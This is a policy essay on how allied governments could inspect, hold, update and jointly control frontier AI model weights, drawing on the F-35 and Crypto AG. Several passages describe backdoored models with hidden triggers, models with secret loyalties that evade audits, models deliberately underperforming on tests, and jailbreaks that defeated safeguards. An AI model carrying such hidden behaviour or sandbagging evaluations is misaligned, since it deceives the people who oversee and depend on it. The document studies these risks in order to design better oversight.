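Every line of source code has a definite meaning that a trained reader can work out. If the makers of a fighter jet secretly wanted its radar to fail over certain coordinates, the code would have to contain a condition that checks the aircraft's position and an instruction that disables the radar. An engineer who found those lines could tell where the radar would fail without flying the aircraft. However, searching millions of lines is slow, and a skilled programmer can disguise a hostile instruction. The engineer must also check that the software on the aircraft was built from the code they inspected.

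An AI model has very little code of this kind. The program that runs it mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and nearly everything that makes the model capable is in its weights. A large model has trillions of them. Each weight contributes a little to many different answers, so no single weight stands for a fact or a rule. An inspector could not learn by reading the weights whether the model would help with a cyberattack. Researchers can find some meaningful patterns inside a model, but they cannot translate a frontier model into a list of rules.

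A hidden instruction is much harder to find in a model's weights than in source code. A developer could train a coding model to introduce subtle flaws when a user mentions a particular ministry and to write sound software for everyone else. That behaviour would be spread across the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so nobody could find it with a text search.

A model's closest equivalent to source code is the record of how the developer made it: the training data, the instructions for grading its answers, and the programs that ran the training. A partner that reads these can look for deliberate sabotage and learn what behaviour the developer was trying to produce. The record is far too large to read in full, and training has effects that nobody intended. The partner would still learn more about the developer's intentions from the record than from the weights,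 and a copy of the weights does not include the record.

A partner that receives a model's weights to inspect also receives the model itself, and needs only chips to run it. Britain would have learned valuable secrets from the F-35's full source code, but would still have had to buy the aircraft. The host of a model therefore has more reason to refuse than the United States had with the F-35, although a partner would learn less from reading weights than from reading code. A partner whose aim is inspection should not bargain for weights as Britain did for code.

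### Five levels of inspection

A partner can learn a good deal about a model without holding it. The main options, from least access to most, are these:

| Level | What the partner can learn | What could stay hidden | What the partner could take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Which tests the developer describes, and their results | Unpublished tests and bad results | Nothing the public lacks |
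| Queries to the released model | How the model and its filters answer the partner's own questions | Abilities behind refusals; hidden triggers; a different version served to others | Answers, which in bulk could help to train an imitation |
| Queries to a version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who defeated its safeguards | Hidden triggers; abilities that the tests fail to bring out | Dangerous answers, such as working attack code |
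| Internal activations, on the developer's premises | Some of the processing behind an answer | Training records; whether customers get the same model | Findings and technical know-how |
| Full copy of the weights | Anything that private testing and further training can reveal | Training records; triggers that nobody finds | The model itself |

Published reports are useful mainly as claims to check. A partner with only Anthropic's report on the Amazon jailbreak, for example, would have to trust the company's choice of test and its interpretation of the results. If the partner could query the same models, it could repeat the test.

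Queries let the partner choose the questions and put a numerical limit on how often a model gives forbidden answers. If it gives them to a fraction *p* of requests of a certain kind, the chance of getting only safe answers to *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to five per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a tester who gets 10,000 safe answers in a row can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. On a service that receives a million such requests a day, that rate still allows up to 300 failures daily.

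The calculation holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones, and a hidden trigger is designed to be something testers will not try. If the trigger is a string of eight random letters, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities. A tester who tried a million different strings would have roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding it. Running more queries would therefore do very little to expose deliberate sabotage, although it would help testers find ordinary faults.

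Refusals also make a model's abilities hard to measure. If the released model declines to explain how to attack a power station, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to or its safeguards stopped it. This matters because someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, and an ordinary user might find a way around them. Testers can measure the underlying ability with a version that has no safeguards. They might place it in a simulated company network, instruct it to take control, and count how many of the necessary steps it completes. They would also need the guarded version, to find out how long a skilled attacker takes to get the same help from it.

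A poor result on such a test does not prove that the ability is absent. The testers may have given the model bad tools or too little time, or the model may have learned in training to do worse when a request looks like a test. Further training on a few correct examples can sometimes reveal an ability that questions alone did not. Testers can use this method without holding the weights if the developer runs the training for them, but then the developer learns what they are looking for.

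Inspectors can also get evidence from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while working on a request, which differ from one request to the next. They can record activations while the model gives answers known to be honest and others known to be dishonest, then train a small program, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart. If the probe later flags a new answer, the inspectors have a reason to look closer. The probe may be wrong, however, because it may have learned some other difference between the two sets, such as tone or length.

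The developer can let inspectors work on its own machines and prevent anyone from copying the weights, but the inspectors then have to trust those machines. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole weights file, can show that the weights on the test machine match those the developer has declared. Confirming that customers are getting the same model also requires checking the servers that handle their requests.

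A British interviewee told Moore and colleagues about a comparable arrangement for the F-35. Britain might have had to set up a facility in the United States to fit its own equipment to the jet. That would have been expensive, and only government staff could have worked there, so British companies would have learned nothing from it. Inspectors' access also depends on the law of the host country. Under the June order, a British inspector in Anthropic's offices would have lost access to Fable 5 along with users in London.

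With a full copy, a partner can use secret test questions, retrain the model to search for concealed abilities, and test for as long as it likes. These advantages matter to an intelligence agency that does not want a foreign company to see what worries it. But even unlimited testing of a copy would not reliably find a well-chosen trigger. The host would give up control of the model for an inspection that might still miss what the partner most fears.

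### What government testers have to work with

Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to both Mythos and Fable, which differ only in their safeguards, so it could compare them. If Mythos completes a task and Fable refuses it, the safeguards are probably responsible. If both fail, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right approach. Early access also gives the developer time to fix a fault before the public can exploit it.

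The Amazon jailbreak came to light within three days of Fable's release, despite testing before release. A small team with limited time will miss things that a much larger number of users can find, so government testers need access after release as well as before it. They also need access to each new version, since a change to the filters or the weights can make earlier results out of date.

Britain has no published equivalent of the testing terms that Anthropic promised Washington when the shutdown ended. The White House's temporary request in September showed how easily ordinary early access can stop. The F-35 dispute suggests that a partner should settle such terms while it still has something to withhold. Drayson made his threat before Britain had signed the next phase of the programme, and Bush gave his promise within eleven weeks. By the time the Pentagon refused the code in 2009, Britain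 had signed, ordered its first three test aircraft and planned two carriers around the F-35.

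## Who holds the weights

An ally with the right to inspect a model can still lose access to it, as British testers did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A partner with the weights in its own data centre could have kept running the model, but thieves could also have stolen the weights, or the partner could have secretly removed the safeguards. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to store a model without giving every ally a readable copy.

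### Four forms of custody

Today one host holds the weights, and partners only send requests to the model. Copies of the weights may already be in many data centers, though, because developers also offer their models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

Each partner could instead hold a full copy of the weights. Belfield includes this option in a plan for a joint project of the United States and its allies. The project would transfer the finished model to a licensed organisation in each member state, which would fine-tune it for local purposes and offer access to users there.

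The members could also encrypt the weights and split the key among themselves. Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without the key. Every member could store the scrambled file, but nobody could run the model until enough members had contributed their pieces of the key.

The last form divides the model itself. A neural network is a series of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input, so one country could run layers 1 to 30 and another layers 31 to 60. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this model splitting and presents it as one way to ensure that a model runs only if all parties agree.

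| Form of custody | What a thief must obtain | What one government can do alone | What happens if a member withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host holds everything | One readable copy from the host | The host can run, alter or cut off the model; a partner can do none of these | A partner loses access; if the host withdraws, every partner does |
| Each partner holds a full copy | One readable copy from any member | Run, alter or copy the model | The member keeps its copy but gets no new versions |
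| Encrypted weights, split key | The encrypted file and enough pieces of the key, or a readable copy from a machine running the model | Refuse its own piece; the government where the model runs can also switch it off, and may be able to copy it | The others carry on if they still have enough pieces |
| Divided layers | Every part, or most parts and the means to train the rest | Stop the model for everyone, but not run it | The model stops until the others replace the missing layers |

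Dividing a model's layers among the members gives each member a continuous veto, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through all the layers. This arrangement also slows the model down. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and London is about 5,900 kilometres from Washington, so each token would spend at least 59 milliseconds crossing the Atlantic and coming back. That adds about a minute to an answer of 1,000 tokens. The data centres could still serve many people by working on many answers at once, but each person would wait longer.

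A divided model is also fragile, because a power cut in one country stops it everywhere. The members could keep spare copies of each other's layers, but this would weaken each member's veto. If three members each hold two of the model's three parts, any two of them can run it without the third, and a thief needs to steal from only two. Each part must also be large, because a thief with 58 of a model's 60 layers might be able to train substitutes for the missing two at a small fraction of the original cost.

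### How to split a key

The standard way to split a key comes from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979). The paper starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses arithmetic instead of padlocks.

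The simplest version relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line and one point does not. Suppose that the secret is 7 and that three governments are to share it so that any two can recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11).

"Modulo 11" means dividing each result by 11 and keeping the remainder, so every number lies between 0 and 10. The first government receives the value at x = 1, which is 10. The second receives the value at x = 2, which is 13 and becomes 2. The third receives the value at x = 3, which is 16 and becomes 5. The secret is the value at x = 0, which nobody receives.

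Any two governments can work back to it:

- **Shares 10 and 2.** The value changes by 2 − 10 = −8 in one step, and −8 is 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. One step back from x = 1 gives 10 − 3 = 7.
- **Shares 2 and 5.** The slope is 5 − 2 = 3. Two steps back from x = 2 give 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.
- **Shares 10 and 5.** The value changes by −5, or 6 modulo 11, in two steps. The slope is again 3, and 10 − 3 = 7.

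A government cannot learn anything about the secret from its own share. The first government knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 4, the slope would be 6; if it were 10, the slope would be 0. Each possible secret fits exactly one slope, and all eleven slopes were equally likely, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely, and a faster computer would not change that. A real scheme works the same way, with a prime number of nearly eighty digits in place of 11.

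For a 3-of-5 split, a parabola replaces the line:

f(x) = s + ax + bx² (modulo a prime),

where s is the secret and a and b are random. Five governments receive the values at x = 1 to 5. Three points fix a parabola, so any three governments can find s and unlock the model. Two points do not, because for every possible secret there is one parabola that passes through both of them. If three governments refuse, the remaining two therefore cannot unlock anything. In general, blocking a k-of-n scheme takes n − k + 1 refusals, which for 3-of-5 is also three.

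Shamir recommended this balance, with n = 2k − 1, because it guards against both loss and theft. The five governments could lose two shares in fires and still open the file, and a thief who stole two shares could not open it. Requiring all five shares would protect better against theft, but any one government could then lock out the others. Shamir warned that such a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group".

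A government that withdraws keeps its share, but the remaining members can make that share useless by choosing a new parabola with the same secret and giving themselves new shares, which do not combine with old ones. They must also destroy their old shares, which still combine with each other. If the former member kept the encrypted file and later found two old shares that the others had failed to destroy, it could unlock the model, even if the others had since encrypted the weights again under a new key.

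### When the weights are in use

Shamir's own example was a company that signs its cheques with a secret key. Three executives insert their cards, and a machine assembles the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key, so the whole key exists for a moment.

Splitthe decryption key among several governments, and it controls only the unlocking of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* points out that a developer must decrypt the weights to use them, and that the chips then need the decrypted weights for as long as they answer questions, which may be months. During that time, an ordinary machine holds the whole model in readable form, and its operator may be able to copy it. An operator with a readable copy no longer needs the other governments' shares of the key.

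The members could program the machine to require new key shares every week. This would stop an honest operator from using the model after permission ran out, but it would not affect a copy already taken. Among allies, the operator would probably be a government agency or a company subject to one government's orders, so a split key protects least against the member with the most opportunity to cheat.

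### Protected machines

Confidential computing is meant to let an operator run a program without being able to read it. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), current AI chips protect the weights in memory and encrypt them as they travel between processors, using keys that the operator never has.

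Partners in another country also need to know that the distant machine really is protected and is running the program they agreed to. Remote attestation provides evidence of this. Combined with a 3-of-5 key, it could work as follows:

1. The five governments examine the program that will run the model and record its cryptographic fingerprint.
2. When the machine starts, its hardware measures the program it has loaded and signs a report with a key built in by the chip's maker.
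3. Each government checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it recorded.
4. Three governments send their shares, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The enclave assembles the key and decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

A new version of the program has a new fingerprint, so the same check can support jointly signed updates.

Britain has already tested a model on a small scale without seeing its weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the British institute that is now the AI Security Institute, and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. Anthropic put a model into an enclave, and the institute put in questions about biology that Anthropic did not see. The test ran in under two hours. A government with secret test questions could use this method without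 asking for a copy of the model, although the trial did not use the largest models.

Attestation moves trust from the operator to the maker of the chip. In the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, the signatures come from Intel and Nvidia, both American companies, so attestation offers little reassurance to a partner whose main worry is an order from the US government. Buying chips from several makers would spread the risk, but *AI Security Priorities* finds no common standard for checking that different makers' enclaves are secure.

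According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the protection also has gaps, and makers of commercial AI chips do not claim that it resists attackers with physical access. A government that hosts the machine has that access for as long as it likes. An enclave therefore makes copying the weights harder for a determined state, but allies should not treat it as proof that the host has no copy. It protects better against a cloud company's staff, or against a partner that would copy the weights only if copying were easy and hard to detect.

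Confidential computing slows chips less than it used to, but the slowdown depends heavily on the set-up. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested one Nvidia H100 chip that had to load several models in turn. The chip did 45 to 70 per cent more work without protection, so protection cut its output by 31 to 41 per cent. Much of the loss came from encrypting and decrypting each model as it was loaded, which a service that runs one model all day would rarely have to do.

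In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Mozilla researchers Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) kept a single model loaded on the same type of chip. They found that protection reduced total output by about 15 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17 per cent for one with 30 billion. Users waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token. The researchers advise planning for 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity.

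Asad and Grunseid measured speed losses of only 1 to 3 per cent on the newer B200 chips. They ran a model with 229 billion parameters and changed only the protection between runs. The protection did not slow the chips' calculations. The delay came from encrypting commands to the chips and traffic between them. The loss rose to between 30 and 40 per cent with standard software that sends many small commands. Both researchers work for a confidential-computing company, and they did not test whether the protection holds. They used a single server with eight chips, so the test did not cover traffic between servers. The largest models need several servers, and the recommended setup for Kimi K3 has sixty-four chips.

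These slowdowns are small enough that speed is no longer the deciding factor. A harder problem is that the developer may still have the unencrypted original. It had the readable weights when training ended, and no test can show that it has deleted every copy. If an American company encrypted a finished model and gave five governments a share each, the arrangement would restrain only the partners, because the United States could go on using the original even if they blocked the encrypted version.

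A locked copy might still be worth having, because a host that would never send readable weights abroad might agree to place locked ones in an ally's data centre. *AI Security Priorities* predicts that enclaves will let developers run private models on hardware they do not own. With a 3-of-5 key, three partners could restart that machine without the host's consent, so an order like the one in June would not necessarily switch it off. To bind the host as well, the members would have to train the model inside protected machines from the start, which is a task for a joint institution. Asad and Grunseid found that protection slowed training by 10 to 13 per cent in tests on eight chips with models of about 40 billion parameters.

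### Calculating without assembling the weights

With multi-party computation, no one holds a readable copy of the weights. Each party holds a share of every weight and computes on its shares, and the parties combine only the final results.

The three shares of 7 can show how this is possible. Suppose that 7 is one of the model's weights and the model has to multiply it by an input of 2. Each government doubles its own share, so 10, 2 and 5 become 9, 4 and 10 modulo 11. Any two of these new shares lie on a line with the value 3 at x = 0, and 3 is 14 modulo 11. The governments have worked out 2 × 7 without any of them seeing the 7. (With a larger prime the answer would come out as 14.)

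Each party can double its share without communicating, but multiplying two secret numbers or comparing them generally requires the parties to exchange messages or prepare extra secret material in advance. A language model performs these operations a vast number of times for each token, which is why the method is so slow.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure AI services, reports that an earlier system called PUMA needed about five minutes per token to run a model with 7 billion parameters shared among three parties. At that rate, an answer of 200 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, would take nearly seventeen hours. Wang and colleagues' protected H100 would generate the same number of tokens in about eight seconds with a model of the same size. PUMA's guarantee holds even if the parties try to learn what they can from the messages they receive, but it assumes that all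 three follow the rules, which an ally that had decided to cheat might not do.

Newer systems are faster, but still far too slow for frontier models. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the running time by about 26 per cent compared with the best earlier system of its kind, in tests with two servers and BERT-large, a small language model from 2018. Most tests stop at models of about that size. Adding members slows the computation further. *Federated Inference* (2026) timed a tiny network at 72 milliseconds with two parties, 108 with three and 158 with four, excluding any delay on the lines between them. Five governments might use the technique for a small model that sorts sensitive records, but for a frontier model they would have to rely on enclaves.

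### Whether more sites mean more theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defined RAND's five security levels, and developers have not moved far up them since. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report as placing both companies below level 3. Even a developer at level 3 cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a state.

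Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile state has a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing readable weights from any one site, and that thefts at different sites are independent. With five sites, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If the five governments store only encrypted files and key shares, and the thief has a 5 per cent chance of getting each share, the chance of getting three or more is about 0.1 per cent. But the model has to run somewhere, and splitting the key does little to protect a running model. One running site brings the total risk back to just over 5 per cent, and five bring it back to about 23 per cent.

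Real sites differ in how secure they are, and their risks are linked. A thief will look for the weakest site, and a flaw in software that all five use could expose all five. Adding a site reduces the risk of theft only if it replaces a weaker one. An ally's military data centre might be better guarded than the developer's own, but a thief can still target the developer's copy as long as it exists.

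Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for level 5 suggests a way to give allies access without adding many sites that hold the weights. The standard is meant to stop operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Machines that can read the weights must sit in a "weight enclave", a closed set of guarded rooms and networks within a single building. There may be several such buildings, but no network may connect their enclaves directly. Offices elsewhere can use the model over encrypted lines if they meet the same standard and have no connection to the internet. An ally could therefore have a secure office at home and send its questions to weights stored in one of two or three enclaves abroad. It would get more privacy than an ordinary customer, but the state hosting the enclave could still cut it off.

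The standard rules out a model whose layers run in different countries, because that would need a permanent link between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance lines against the most capable states, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers on each line.

The standard also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, using equipment that physically cannot exceed the limit. This works because weights are far larger than text. At 100 kilobytes per second, an enclave could send out about 16,000 English words every second, but a thief using the whole line would need about six months to extract a file the size of Kimi K3. The limit protects against hackers and dishonest employees, but it does not restrain a government that owns the building and can replace the equipment, unless the other members can inspect it. *Mechanisms to Verify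 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly favours keeping weights in a few places, with security that another party can verify, partly because monitoring how a model is used requires knowing everywhere it runs.

No developer can reach this level of security quickly. Thiergart and colleagues want it to be possible by 2028 or 2029, and they concentrate on buildings and chips that developers would have to plan years ahead. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to bring the United States to that level. An ally that hopes to host an enclave would need to make a comparable effort, and until it did, the United States would have a good security reason to refuse it the weights.

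A model's advantages can be lost even if its weights are secure. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of collecting billions of tokens from American models through ordinary requests, often under disguised accounts, to train their own models. No form of custody over the weights would have stopped this. RAND also notes in a later report that developers can keep weights in one place, while the techniques for building a model are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Allied engineers who helped to run a shared model would take some of that knowledge home, even if they never saw the weights.

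## Who controls updates, replacement and shutdown

A partner government with its own copy of the weights still depends on the developer for every later version. A partner that uses the model over a network may find it replaced overnight.

### From the developer's change to the partner's machine

The developer may update the model itself by training its weights further, or update the software around it by adjusting the filters or rewriting the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The developer then tests whether the new version does better on the intended tasks and whether it has become worse or more dangerous on others.

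Next, the developer signs the new version. The developer has two linked numbers, one secret and one public. It combines the secret number with the file's fingerprint to produce a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public number. If somebody changes even one weight in transit, the check fails. A partner can use a valid signature to confirm who released the file, but not whether the file is safe.

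The last step is distribution. With a hosted model, the developer installs the new version on its own servers, and the partner's next request goes to that version. The partner cannot refuse the change and may not notice it. With a local copy, the partner's staff download the file, check the signature, and decide whether and when to install it.

Switching to a new model, even a better one, can disrupt the work of people who did not choose the change. Instructions that an agency spent months writing for one version may work badly with the next. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes guidance that instructions written for earlier models were often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and might need changing or removing. Users of a hosted service also cannot assume that the same model answers every request. When the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5 before its launch, the service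 passed about 8 per cent of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

### How quickly a frozen copy ages

A copy without updates soon falls behind newer models. The best score on an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests of what models can do, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model from a year earlier, at 130. Old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new models and tests, according to Globaia, which charts the index.

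Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models when Anthropic released it in November 2025. About a year later, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* ranked it 65th of 248, with a score of 152 against 173 for the best model. A partner that had received a copy on the release date and no updates since would be 21 points behind the best model.

The partner's copy also has to compete with models that anyone can download. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. In cyber capabilities they were six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. So a frozen copy of the best closed model is likely to lose its advantage over free models within about half a year. However, the leading open-weight model for cyber work came from a Chinese company, Z.ai, and an American ally might not trust it to search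 for flaws in the ally's own networks.

How much a model's age matters depends on the work. A ministry can use the same model for years to translate routine letters. A cyber agency is competing with attackers, so even if its copy works as well as it did last year, it may miss flaws that an attacker's newer model finds.

### The F-35 without American support

Allied air forces had a similar worry in March 2025. The US government had just cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and newspapers in several European countries asked whether it could also disable its allies' F-35s with a hidden "kill switch". Belgium's chief of defence said there was no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with their electronics from outside. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said on 18 March that "there is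 no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, *No, there's no 'kill switch'*, 2025).

No public evidence contradicts these denials, although partners without the source code cannot fully check them. But the US government does not need a kill switch to take the aircraft out of use. *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2025) describes how a fleet would decline if American support stopped. Many electronic components come in sealed boxes that air forces must send to designated facilities for repair. An air force could keep some jets flying for a while with stockpiled spares and parts taken from other jets, but fewer would fly each month.

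Stacie Pettyjohn, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that F-35s without software updates could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down. Before each mission, crews load files that describe enemy air defences and help to plan a route around them. A unit in the United States prepares and tests these files for partner countries under American rules. Eleven countries pay the unit's full cost, but US policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States.

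Israel is the exception, having negotiated the right to operate its jets outside the American logistics network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs spare parts from abroad. The US still controls the network. *Access denied* (Hunt, 2025) points out that BAE Systems, the largest non-American equipment supplier, knows how its parts connect to the aircraft but not how the systems they connect to work.

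A local copy of an AI model would hold up better without outside support than an F-35 would, because its weights do not wear out and the partner can make up for some missing updates by giving it recent documents. The chips it runs on do wear out, and replacements would probably have to come from an American company. A hosted model is much more vulnerable than the aircraft because its developer does have a remote off-switch, as the June 2026 shutdown showed.

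### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines founded in 1952, kept supporting its government customers while working against them. The company belonged to the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. Swissinfo reports that more than 100 countries bought its machines, believing it to be a neutral Swiss business. The two agencies rigged the machines so that they could easily break customers' codes, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020).

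A signature on an AI model protects a partner against an outsider who tampers with the file, but not against the developer or a government that controls the developer. Similarly, checking that a machine came from Crypto AG would not have helped its customers, because the company itself sold rigged machines.

The weakness could also be in the instructions for using a machine. According to another Swissinfo article, Crypto AG's first machine was so good that American intelligence had a special manual produced to give certain customers easily cracked codes. The closest equivalent for AI would be a sound model with different standing instructions for one ministry. A partner therefore has to test the exact version and settings it will use, rather than rely on a good result for another customer.

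A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's foreign intelligence service had known about the secret ownership of Crypto AG since 1993. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), the inquiry also found that the service used this knowledge to decrypt foreign communications and failed to inform the responsible minister. An intelligence agency that finds a hidden weakness in a shared model may likewise prefer to exploit it, so partners need at least one tester with a duty to report to someone outside that agency.

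The CIA and the BND secretly owned a manufacturer for decades so that they could read other governments' messages. Intelligence agencies would be at least as tempted by control of a model that drafts a government's documents and checks its software. None of this is evidence against any AI company.

### How well auditors find hidden behaviour

Current audits often miss deliberately hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models, each trained to have one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. When it used ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs.

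The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by using a second AI model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internal activations did less well, so a partner with the weights might not have a large advantage over one that could only ask the model questions. The investigator was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. But it started with the information that each model was hiding something. A government's auditors would not have that information, and they could not make ten accusations in the hope that one was right.

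Access to a model's training data may help auditors find a hidden loyalty more than questioning the model does. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model missed a narrow hidden loyalty unless they knew whom the model served. Screening the training data turned up the examples that had taught the model this loyalty.

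Auditors who already trust the previous version of a model can also examine what an update changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared altered models with the original to find secret phrases that switched on bad behaviour. The method measures how strongly the changes in the weights respond to each word or word fragment, then checks whether that response is unusual compared with a few harmless updates. In all fourteen ordinary cases, its top candidate was part of the secret phrase.

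These were small models, with a few hundred million parameters. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the hidden behaviour. TrojAI, a US government research programme that Khilar quotes, concluded that analysing weights is much less effective on large models. The comparison also requires a closely related model that the auditors trust, which they won't have if a developer trains its next model from scratch. Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network, whoever builds the weights can hide a trigger that no practical test will find.

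### What would make an update easier to trust

Since a clean audit is weak evidence, partners have to limit what an untrusted update can do and make it harder for one government to impose it. The easiest protection to negotiate is a fixed version. The contract names the version, forbids changes for an agreed period, and requires notice, perhaps six months, before the developer retires it. That notice gives the partner time to test the replacement and rewrite its instructions for the new model. But the developer has to keep running an old model, including any faults it has fixed in newer ones, and an order from the host state would still override the contract.

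Partners also need to know that the version they receive is the one that was tested. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration before release. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, filters and standing instructions would have shown that the final product differed from the tested one, but the institute would still have needed time to repeat its tests.

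A partner with a local copy can run the new version alongside the old one before switching. It gives both the same few thousand past tasks and has its staff examine the cases where the answers differ. It should do this on machines with no outside connection, since a hostile update could otherwise send out the partner's files during the tests. If the staff find nothing alarming, a few less important offices can use the new version first.

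Several governments could also make their approval a technical condition of installation. With five members and a threshold of three, a jointly signed update could work like this:

1. The developer sends the new version and its fingerprint to all five governments.
2. Each government tests the version and, if satisfied, signs the fingerprint with its own secret key.
3. Every machine that runs the model has the five matching public keys and checks the signatures.
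4. The machine loads the new version only if at least three signatures are valid.

Secret sharing could do the same job with a single split key, but separate signatures leave a record of who approved what.

A host that wanted to plant a hidden behaviour would then have to persuade two other governments to sign, or get the update past their tests. The protection depends on whether the governments test in different ways. Suppose each tester has a 58 per cent chance of finding the behaviour, the best rate in AuditBench. If three testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.42³, or about 7 per cent. If they all use the same tools and make the same mistakes, the chance is 42 per cent. Allies that pool their testing to save money could therefore lose most of the benefit of three signatures.

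Joint signing has two other limits. Like a split key, it does not restrain an operator who already has readable weights. It also cannot make a developer deliver a good update, although three governments can use it to block a bad one. If the developer stops sending new versions, the members are left with the copy they last approved, which becomes outdated as fast as any other frozen copy.

### Rules that several governments set on the chip

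The signature check would be much harder to avoid if it were moved into the AI chip itself. Three linked reports from 2025, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, propose a way to do this called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If somebody opened the case, the device would wipe its secrets and might destroy the chip. The second processor could encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved devices with particular safeguards. It could also enforce rules about what the chip may compute, and a group of states could control those rules.

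Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how the states could change the rules. In their basic version, a small group of major states or blocs, the "approvers", must all sign each update. Each update expires after a set period, such as three months, and a chip without a valid update stops working. The expiry date forces owners to install security fixes and prevents one state from quietly keeping old rules that everyone else has given up.

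But it also lets any approver shut down everybody's chips, including those in allied hospitals, by refusing to sign and letting the current rules run out. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needed too many signatures, a minority could again use the threat of a shutdown to pressure the others. One possible remedy is to keep each state's signing key in a protected device that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting updates.

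A permanent ability to run certain approved models would be a better safeguard for a dependent ally. Aarne and Petrie consider chips that would guarantee this, whatever happened to later updates. A partner could then lose access to new versions but not to the one its hospitals already used. They warn, however, that such fallback rules would be very hard to build into early devices. The chips would also still be able to run an approved model if it turned out to have a dangerous flaw.

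In 2025 the whole system existed only as a design, though some components were already available, including confidential computing on commercial AI chips and open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers options from new software on existing chips to purpose-built hardware. Petrie and colleagues expect strong physical protection and reliable checking to take several years, and they accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

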